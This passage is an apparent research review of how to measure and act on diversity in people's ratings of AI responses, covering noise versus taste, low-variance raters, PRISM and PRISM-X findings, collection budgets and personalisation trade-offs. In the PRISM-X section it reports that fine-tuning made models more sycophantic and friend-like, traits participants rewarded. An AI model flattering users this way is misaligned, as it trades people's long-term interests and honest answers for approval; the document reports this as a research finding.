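| Everyone chooses short 90% of the time | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Half are indifferent, half choose short 90% of the time | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
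| Half choose short 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.169 | 0.009 | 0.160 |

In the indifferent population, about a third of users choose the same kind of response at least seven times out of ten. A developer looking only at the shares might conclude that some users like short responses and others like long ones. Users in the third population really do differ, but only in how much they care about length, since none of them prefers long responses.

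This correction fails for straightliners, who give every response the same score. Someone who scores everything 50 appears to have no sampling variance, so the formula treats their average as a perfectly measured opinion. If 5% of users do this and everyone else has the same true average of 70, the corrected variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 19, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The developer has to identify straightliners by other means before calculating the variance.

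The correction also assumes that the errors in a user's ratings are independent. If someone is in a bad mood for a whole session, all their scores may fall. Repeated ratings within that session would then understate the noise, and the corrected variance would be too large.

### The spread of average ratings in PRISM

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculated the average rating given by each of 1,395 PRISM users and found that these averages have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which they interpreted as substantial disagreement between users.

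Sampling noise explains only a small part of the spread in users' average ratings. PRISM users gave about 49 ratings each, and Raj estimated that the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. The sampling variance of a user's average is then about 23.5² / 49 = 11, and the observed variance across users is 11.5² = 132. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves 121, or a standard deviation of 11 points.

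However, differences in users' baseline scores could produce all of the remaining variance of 121. Raj estimates the variance of these offsets in PRISM at about 116. If one person's scores centre on 60 and another's on 82, their averages differ by 22 points even if they rank every response in the same order.

Average ratings can also miss real disagreement, as two pairs of users show: Ana and Ben, whose scores are given above, and a new pair, Lena and Milo.

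| Users | Scores for responses A and B | Variance of the two users' averages | Variance due to different tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena and Milo | 64 and 60; 84 and 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben | 74 and 66; 66 and 74 | 0 | 16 |

Even if offsets partly reflect how satisfied people are, or how good the responses they received were, they don't show that people disagree about which responses are better.

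*PEARL* also reports the standard deviation of users' average ratings for each of the 21 language models in PRISM, which is above 13 points for every model. The paper interprets this as evidence that people judge the same output very differently. But PRISM users rarely saw the same output, and they rated only about two responses per model on average. An average of two ratings has a standard deviation of about 17 points from noise alone.

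### Separating taste from habits and slips

A better measure has to separate the reasons one person's score for a response differs from another's. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework from psychology and survey research for this purpose. In a psychological test, the true value belongs to the person taking it, but when people label data, the true value may belong to the item or to the combination of a person and an item.

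For ratings of AI responses, a simplified version of their framework is

score = shared value + personal habit + personal taste + noise.

| Component | Meaning | Data needed to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | How much people in general like this response | Many people rating the same response |
| Personal habit | How generous or harsh this person is with all responses | Many responses rated by the same person |
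| Personal taste | How much this person's lasting view of this response departs from the general view | Several people rating the same responses, with repeats |
| Noise | What changes when the person rates the response again | Repeats |

The personal taste component of ratings measures how much preferences differ across a population. The spread of people's average ratings mostly measures their scoring habits. If each person rates each response only once, taste and noise are indistinguishable, because both appear as unexplained departures from the person's usual score.

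Chew and colleagues also allow for items that are difficult for everyone. They tested the framework on *VariErr NLI*, a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, labelling 500 items and explaining their labels. Two months later, the annotators reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), much of the original disagreement disappeared after annotators reviewed their own and each other's labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected on reviewing their own work. It rose to 0.69 after validation by the other annotators. The first rise is better evidence of error, because removing labels that other people reject would raise agreement even if those labels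 expressed a legitimate minority view.

Whether error rates vary more across items or across annotators also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the standard deviation on the model's log-odds scale was 0.74 across items and 0.30 across annotators. When they defined it as a label that the annotator later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 across items and 1.19 across annotators. The 1.19 estimate is very uncertain because there were only four annotators, but it suggests that people differ in how often they stand by their own judgements.

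Annotators' ratings may differ consistently even when their preferences don't. Ghafouri's team warns in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will give the same scores again next week, so repeating the ratings can't reveal the problem. The remedy is to ask a more specific question and check how annotators understood it.

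### Disagreement and consistency in existing datasets

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose describing a dataset by four characteristics before using it to test personalisation: disagreement between users, consistency within users, the presence of minority users, and the room for personalisation. They applied these to three datasets. The users in P-SOUPS are artificial and have opposing preferences by design. TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, contains choices by real people, and the researchers used the five most active. In their version of PersonalLLM, eight reward models act as users.

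| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagrees | Pairs on which at least 30% disagree with the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The first measure of disagreement depends heavily on the number of users, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one dissenter. The second measure is less sensitive to a single careless answer.

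Neither measure shows that the TL;DR annotators have different tastes. Suppose all five have identical tastes, but 40% of pairs are so close that each annotator chooses at random, and each makes a mistake on 4% of the rest. If all five judge every pair, they are not unanimous on 49% of pairs, at least two disagree with the majority on 26%, and each annotator agrees with the majority 85% of the time. These figures almost exactly match the reported ones. The real annotators may well differ in taste, but showing it would require each annotator to rate the same pairs more than once.

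Dong and colleagues recognise this gap. Artificial users are perfectly consistent by construction, but the paper's table has a question mark for the consistency of TL;DR because measuring it would require repeated annotations.

A minority user can be defined as one who agrees with the majority less than half the time. Some of the reward models in PersonalLLM meet this definition, with agreement as low as 33%. A user who answers at random agrees with the majority about 50% of the time, so a figure near 50% could mean carelessness, indifference or a taste that is unusual on only some questions. P-SOUPS users have strong, consistent preferences but still score near 50%, because they disagree with one another so often that different users form the majority on different questions.

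Personalisation can improve on a pooled model's accuracy only up to a limit set by how consistent users are. That limit is higher than the rate at which users repeat their choices. Someone who mislabels 20% of pairs gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but a model that perfectly captured their true preferences would predict 80% of their choices. If the pooled model predicts 75%, personalisation can add at most 5 percentage points.

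These characteristics affect which method looks best. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 36% between personalisation methods when users strongly disagreed. P-SOUPS, whose users are artificial, is the only one of their three datasets in which users disagree strongly on nearly every pair.

### Many raters or many ratings from each

With a fixed budget, a researcher has to decide between recruiting more people and collecting more judgements from each. The bound of Barreto and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, bears on this choice. If m raters judge n examples each, the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and on the whole population satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

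gap ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is how much a user's loss varies from example to example, averaged over users, and B is how much average loss varies between users. Collecting more examples per user reduces the effect of W, but only adding more users reduces the effect of B.

The next table shows the bound for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The first three rows each use 10,000 examples.

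| Raters | Examples per rater | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.027 |
| 200 | Unlimited | 0.026 |

With 200 raters, going from 50 examples each to an unlimited number barely helps.

The bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data, and Barreto and colleagues prove a similar one for a model fitted to the data. Neither bound measures how diverse preferences are, because W and B are variances of the model's loss, which unreliable users also affect. Suppose a pooled model predicts an 88% chance that people choose the popular response. Before rescaling, its average loss is 0.37 for a user who chooses that response 88% of the time and 1.13 for one who chooses at random. Having both kinds of user in the population increases B, even if no one prefers the unpopular response.

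The plan with the tightest bound, one example per person, also rules out any correction for noise, because nobody judges anything twice.

In practice, recruiting a person costs something even before they judge anything, which favours collecting more from each. A standard result from survey sampling gives the number of examples per rater that minimises (W/n + B)/m for a given budget:

n = √((W/B) × (cost of recruiting a person / cost of one judgement)).

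With the values above, W/B is 4. If recruiting someone costs as much as nine judgements, n is √(4 × 9) = 6, far fewer than the 15–20 repeats per person that a reliability test requires. A sensible compromise is to collect a few judgements from many people and repeats from only some of them.

### Responses that people can disagree about

A study can detect a difference in preferences only if the responses people rate differ in the relevant way, however many people it recruits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the language model offers only secular replies, nobody can show which kind they prefer, and religious users may score all the replies about the same.

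The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose one of four responses to each: two that expressed opposite values, a balanced one and the default response of a Llama model. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on global values. One contrasts secular with traditional values, and the other contrasts self-expression with "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

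A person's score on each dimension is the average of their choices, each counted as 0 for one pole, 0.5 for balanced or 1 for the other pole. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of poles. The 21 language models tested almost always gave secular and self-expressive answers in English. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

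Some of the spread in people's scores must be noise. Each person saw about seven prompts per dimension, assuming the dimensions had equal numbers of prompts. If people chose at random between the three value-based responses, about a quarter of them would score more than 0.2 away from the middle on a given dimension. The sampling variance would be about 0.024, so a researcher would have to subtract roughly that much from the observed variance before treating the rest as differences in values.

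To make responses more varied, the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. This is a form of what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. The next table shows how often a set of four contained at least one response of each underrepresented kind, averaged across models.

| | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
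|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

They then tested whether language models could learn each of the four values from PRISM prompts. With independently sampled responses, fine-tuned models were hardly better at expressing a value than the original model. With negatively correlated samples, a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers about 70–90% of the time. Sampling one model this way also worked better than using PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. The experiment shows that varied responses make a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't measure how many people hold that preference, because GPT-4o supplied the preference labels and judged the results.

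The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. The survey had 15,000 participants, while 3,603 annotators supplied the dataset's comparisons.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

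Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which can help distinguish a considered preference from a careless click. The prompts with at least ten annotators let researchers measure disagreement about the same responses directly, but not separate it from noise.

More varied responses are particularly useful for studying users like Femi, whose scores were close together only because the responses were alike. If the standard deviation of response quality doubles, one rating gives as much information about the user's slope as four did before.

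People will probably disagree more about responses written to differ in values than about ordinary ones. Disagreement about value-differing responses shows how far people's preferences can diverge, but a typical user of an assistant may rarely have to choose between such responses.

Disagreement also does not guarantee that a model can learn individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from per-user terms on this same dataset. People may disagree about particular prompts without any of them having a general preference that their model could represent, or the disagreement may be partly noise. This result is compatible with the survey because it tests whether a person's past choices help to predict new ones, while the survey describes how choices vary across people.

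### A collection plan for a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 24,000 ratings. The following plan combines a broad sample with enough repeats to correct for noise.

| Stage | People | Ratings per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session: three prompts with four responses each | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Second session: new responses | 200 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Second session: repeats from the first two stages | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |

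In the first session, the developer assigns each person three prompts at random from a pool of 60, so about 50 people rate each response. Half the prompts come with ordinary responses and half with deliberately varied ones. The developer compares the spread of each person's scores with the spread of other people's scores for the same responses, so that nobody counts as a low-variance user merely because the responses they rated were similar.

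The second session includes 100 of the 200 people with the smallest relative spread and 100 of the other 800. This gives 2,000 repeats from low-variance users, enough to estimate their average noise variance to within about 6% if the noise follows a bell curve and is similar across the group. When calculating figures for the whole population, the developer counts each low-variance participant as two people and each of the others as eight. The developer also includes a few plainly wrong responses among the new ones as an attention check.

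The developer should then report:

- how often users disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements, and the corrected disagreement rate, with near-ties included;
- the between-user variance before and after subtracting sampling variance, with separate figures for average scores and for tastes;
- the reliability of low-variance users' ratings and of everyone else's;
- how many users and pairs each filter removed, and how many of those users had low variance;
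- separate results for ordinary responses and deliberately varied ones.

Each figure needs a margin of error. The developer can calculate one by repeatedly drawing a random sample of people, with all their ratings, and seeing how much the figure varies between samples. Drawing individual ratings instead would make the margin too small, because ratings from the same person reflect the same habits and tastes.

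## Deciding how an assistant should treat a low-variance user

When a user's ratings leave their tastes unclear, the developer can give them the population default, meaning the replies that suit the average user, act on the weak estimate of their tastes, or ask them to compare responses that differ more. The developer must separately decide whether to train the shared model on the user's ratings at full weight, at reduced weight or not at all.

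### What each choice can cost

The population default doesn't harm an indifferent user. But it is a poor fit for a user who has firm preferences and rates on a narrow scale, whenever those preferences differ from the popular ones. The same is true for an inattentive user, who also has preferences even though the ratings don't show them.

Acting on a weak preference estimate most helps users who rate within a narrow range, because small differences between their scores can still rank replies correctly. Inattentive users get replies selected on the basis of noise in their ratings, which is worse than getting the default. Indifferent users may get longer or warmer replies for no good reason, but they hardly mind.

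Asking low-variance users for more comparisons takes up their time, and indifferent users gain nothing from it. Inattentive users may click through the new comparisons too, so at least one pair should include a plainly wrong answer.

Downweighting or excluding a user mainly affects other people. Leaving out inattentive raters improves the shared model. Leaving out indifferent raters makes it overestimate how much people care, and leaving out narrow-scale raters removes real tastes from the data. Downweighting has all three effects to a smaller degree.

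A developer may also have evidence other than ratings. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares ways of picking the best of 64 candidate responses for a user. On three datasets, a ranker with a content profile of the user but no preference labels did about as well as VPL, which needs labelled pairs from that user. Flat ratings wouldn't hinder such a ranker, but a profile may show a person's interests and not how they like an assistant to answer.

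### A table of expected losses

Suppose a low-variance user has a 50% chance of being indifferent to reply length, a 30% chance of having firm preferences but rating on a narrow scale, and a 20% chance of being inattentive. Among people who care about length, 70% prefer short replies and 30% prefer long ones, whether or not they rate attentively. They lose 10 points when a reply is the wrong length.

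The assistant gives short replies by default. The weak estimate of a user's taste is right 90% of the time for a narrow-scale user and 50% of the time for an inattentive one. Asking the user takes half a point of effort. It identifies a narrow-scale user's taste 95% of the time and reveals when a user is inattentive, in which case the assistant keeps to short replies.

The last three rows show the harm to other users through the shared model. Giving an inattentive user full weight causes a loss of 4 points, while excluding an indifferent or narrow-scale user causes a loss of 1 or 2. The harm grows with the square of the error in the weight, so giving any of these users half weight causes a quarter of the loss. All these numbers are invented.

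| Decision | Indifferent (50%) | Firm preferences, narrow scale (30%) | Inattentive (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the default | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Act on the weak estimate | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.30 |
| Ask for clearer comparisons | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Train at full weight | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Train at half weight | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Exclude from training | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 |

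Asking and half weight do best here, but the first three options are close. With these losses, the weak estimate beats the default whenever the user is more likely to have a narrow scale than to be inattentive. The chance that the user is indifferent doesn't affect that comparison, because an indifferent user loses nothing either way. Asking beats the default when the chance of a narrow scale is above 20%.

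A quick attention check can change the decision. If the user passes it, the developer can largely rule out inattention, and the other two probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The expected loss is then 0.38 for acting on the weak estimate, 0.69 for asking further questions and 1.13 for the default. The developer should also give the user's ratings full weight in training.

### The case for the average, and the people it fails

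When a developer knows little about someone, the average user's preferences are usually a good guess. Using them requires no profile, so it raises fewer privacy concerns. Eldagla and colleagues also found that per-user terms didn't reliably improve prediction on real ratings.

A baseball example shows both the strength and the weakness of predicting from a group average. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits the 1970 batting averages of 18 players. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts that produce a hit. The paper reports a typical error of 0.065 when each player's first 45 attempts are used to predict the rest of his season, and 0.037 when the group average of 0.265 is predicted for everyone.

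But one of the players, Roberto Clemente, was an exceptional batter who averaged 0.400 in his first 45 attempts and 0.346 afterwards. As a prediction of his later average, the group average was 0.081 too low. A standard shrinkage estimate, which combined his record with the group's, was 0.290, still 0.056 too low. Using his early average alone would have been hardly any better, since it was 0.054 too high.

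The standard method moves every person's estimate towards the average by the same proportion. Pericchi and Perez recommend assuming a distribution with heavier tails, in which exceptional people are less rare. Suppose the standard method halves every estimate's distance from the average, so that an estimate 6 standard errors away moves by 3. With a double exponential distribution, the movement levels off at about 1 standard error. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the same estimate moves by less than half a standard error.

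Heavier tails protect people whose data clearly set them apart, but they do little for someone with unusual views who has given only four ratings. An estimate from four ratings is so imprecise that it will seldom be many standard errors from the average.

The main argument against the default is that the same people lose in every conversation. In the table, narrow-scale users with firm preferences lose 3 points on average under the default, but those who like short replies lose nothing and those who like long ones lose 10. If the assistant asks, they each lose 1 point, whichever length they like. A developer who wants to limit the harm to the worst-off users therefore has a stronger reason to ask than one who considers only expected losses.

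The harm is also unfair if the people with little data come mostly from groups that the dataset already underrepresents. Raj, whose shrinkage method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, raises this possibility. A model that personalises by learning from other users may not fully solve the problem. Dong and colleagues studied an artificial user in PersonalLLM who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, a model trained on that user alone succeeded, and a personalised model trained on everyone succeeded only partly. But a separate model needs plenty of data, which a new user with unusual views doesn't have.

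### What people thought of personalised assistants

The best evidence on how much a user loses by getting the default comes from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they had given their ratings. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
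- the same model after fine-tuning on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants;
- a version fine-tuned on individual preferences with P-RLHF;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants did this four times, once for each of the three kinds of topic in PRISM and once about their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they picked the best opening reply, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, but did not actually pay.

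| Model | Share of first choices after the opening reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model | Weekly price, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

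Pooled fine-tuning achieved three-quarters of the gain in ratings, so for the average participant, the choice of default mattered more than whether the model adapted to them. Kirk and colleagues suggest one reason for the small gap. If people returned to the same topics as before, the pooled model may already have learnt what suits people who ask about them. The averages can't show whether a few participants with unusual tastes gained much more than the rest.

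The prompted model did poorly, which suggests that using a profile can be worse than not using one. Its replies were the shortest, which accounts for much of the poor result. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts, so prompting may work better with the strongest models.

Length affected the other results too. Each additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it by 1.57. Controlling for length greatly reduced the advantage of pooled fine-tuning, but the individually fine-tuned model kept a significant lead over the unmodified one.

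Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants rewarded both traits in their ratings, but Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may harm people in the long run. A default trained on ratings can therefore include flattery that a low-variance user never rewarded.

Testing the options on simulated users would be cheaper, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, but they chose the same favourite as the person they imitated in only 32.3% of trials. Guessing would give 25%. When GPT-4o judged the participant's own conversations instead, it matched the favourite 40.1% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the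 time.

The order of the models also affected GPT-4o's rankings. In the conversations it conducted itself, it ranked whichever model came first as best in 44.9% of trials. Simulations like these may help a developer choose a default for a whole population, but they poorly predict how an unusual individual would react to that default.

### When a better reward model doesn't give better replies

An assistant also needs a way to use a user's estimated tastes when it generates text. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward-guided decoding, which avoids training a separate assistant for each user. As the language model generates text, the method scores each candidate for the next word or word fragment. The score combines the candidate's probability under the language model with the reward model's rating of the text up to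 and including that candidate.

A reward model can rank finished responses well and still give poor guidance on half-written ones. Rezk and colleagues therefore measured how often the combined score favoured the response that a user preferred. On the summary dataset TL;DR, Kendall's tau between this measure and the reward model's own accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

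They then tested the generated text itself with a new benchmark, Pref-LaMP, which contains researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. This allows a direct comparison between a personalised model's title and the researcher's own. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, several reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 percentage points led to almost identical titles. Their scores for word overlap with the real titles were all between 45.9 and 46.0.

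Showing the language model a few relevant examples of the author's earlier titles worked better, scoring 48.9. Examples can help with a low-variance user who has written text of their own, but they are less useful if the only examples are pairs of responses the user scored almost equally.

The reward models' scores were also an unreliable measure of their own effect. One model scored its guided output above the unguided output nearly every time, although the guided output overlapped slightly less with the real titles. A developer who evaluates personalisation with the same reward model that guided it could conclude that a low-variance user is very satisfied with replies that are no better than before.

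Matching a title is a narrow test, however. An author's own title is only one of many they might like, and people don't always want an assistant to write as they do. The results also come from guided decoding with fairly small models, so they don't show that fine-tuning would fail in the same way.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a partial counterexample. Each of its test pairs contains one response that meets a user's specific requirements and one written to ignore them. Reward models' scores on this benchmark correlated more closely with the quality of generated replies than their scores on earlier personalisation benchmarks did. This was true both when the reward model picked the best of several replies and when it was used to train the language model. Accuracy may therefore be a better guide to behaviour if the test pairs differ in ways that matter to the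 user. But none of the pairs represents a user who is indifferent between the two responses, and the responses that met the requirements also scored somewhat higher on general helpfulness.

Accuracy can also fail to reflect an effect on behaviour. Raj's method leaves pair accuracy unchanged, but it made a difference when he used rewards to train a language model on PRISM. The uncorrected reward collapsed as the model moved further from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. The sizes of predicted preferences can therefore matter in training even when the predicted winners stay the same, which is a reason to estimate weak preferences as weak.

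Other people or models cannot easily replace the user as judges of the replies. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper concludes that the person receiving the reply should ideally judge it.

### The safety cost of following individual tastes

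The table is based on the assumption that acting on a weak estimate does not harm an indifferent user. That holds if personalisation changes only the length of replies, but fitting a model to one person can also alter its other judgements. Dong and colleagues call any resulting loss in performance a "personalisation tax". They took a reward model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned responses, fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

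Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, where fine-tuning also made the model much better at predicting individual preferences. On TL;DR, where users mostly agree, safety, reasoning and the accuracy of predicted preferences all stayed about the same.

These figures describe a reward model's judgements, so they don't show how often an assistant would produce unsafe replies. The users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are artificial. The losses are measured against the model before fine-tuning, so they include any harm that further training on those datasets would cause even without personalisation.

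Even so, the risk matters when deciding whether to personalise for low-variance users. Someone with strong, well-measured tastes may gain enough from personalisation to justify careful safety testing. A user whose estimated preferences are mostly noise faces the same risk for little benefit. A developer can reduce the risk by letting the per-user term affect only style, such as length and tone, and using a shared model for safety and accuracy. The developer should still test the combined system, because style can affect safety. For instance, a user who likes short replies may stop seeing an important warning about a medicine.

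### Who decides, and what the user can see

Dong and colleagues note that a fairly small group of researchers and organisations currently decides what language models should aim for. Personalisation could give users more of a say, though it could also reinforce their biases and create filter bubbles. Low-variance users still have little say if the developer alone decides what their flat scores mean.

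Who should make each decision depends on who would be affected by a mistake. Reply length affects almost nobody but the user, so the user's own choice should override both the default and the model's estimate. Excluding someone's ratings from training affects everyone else, so the developer has to decide, but can tell the person and explain why. Safety limits also protect other people, so an individual's ratings shouldn't loosen them.

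Users can correct an inferred profile only if they can understand it. They can easily check a sentence such as "You don't seem to mind whether replies are short or long", but not the numbers in an embedding. The developer can also show two replies, state which one the model predicts the user will prefer, and invite a correction. For a narrow-scale user, one correction may be more informative than many further ratings between 66 and 74.

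PRISM-X suggests that people would use such a feature. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants their own descriptions of their ideal AI, written two years earlier. Although 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, 46.8% edited it when given the chance. These participants were checking their own words, so a profile inferred by a model might need more correction.

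Participants also preferred methods that rely on what they deliberately tell the system. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they rated methods such as stated preferences and ratings 74.2 on average, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history 52.5. A low-variance user is therefore likely to prefer a direct question to a search of their old conversations.

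The assistant should word its question neutrally, because some people agree with whatever statement they see. "Do you prefer short replies, long replies, or does it depend on the question?" is better than "You like short replies, don't you?" The user should also be able to answer "I don't mind" or skip the question.

Data protection law similarly distinguishes choosing something from failing to object. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 32 UK GDPR* reproduces the rule that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent to processing personal data. Orrick (2019) describes a European court ruling on a website that pre-ticked its cookie box. The court reasoned that a visitor who left the tick in place might not have read the accompanying information or even noticed the box.

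The same problem arises in PRISM, where a score of 50 may only mean that the participant never moved the slider. The law on consent doesn't determine how a developer should interpret ratings, and an assistant needs some default for people who express no view. But the developer has no grounds for recording that those people approve of the default.

Treating flat scores as approval can also make the mistake permanent. Suppose a user would like detailed replies but gets short ones by default. They rate only short replies, so their scores stay close together, and the developer takes this as further evidence that the user is content. To avoid this, the developer can mark the preference as unknown, occasionally offer a short and a detailed reply side by side, and keep the length setting where the user can find it.
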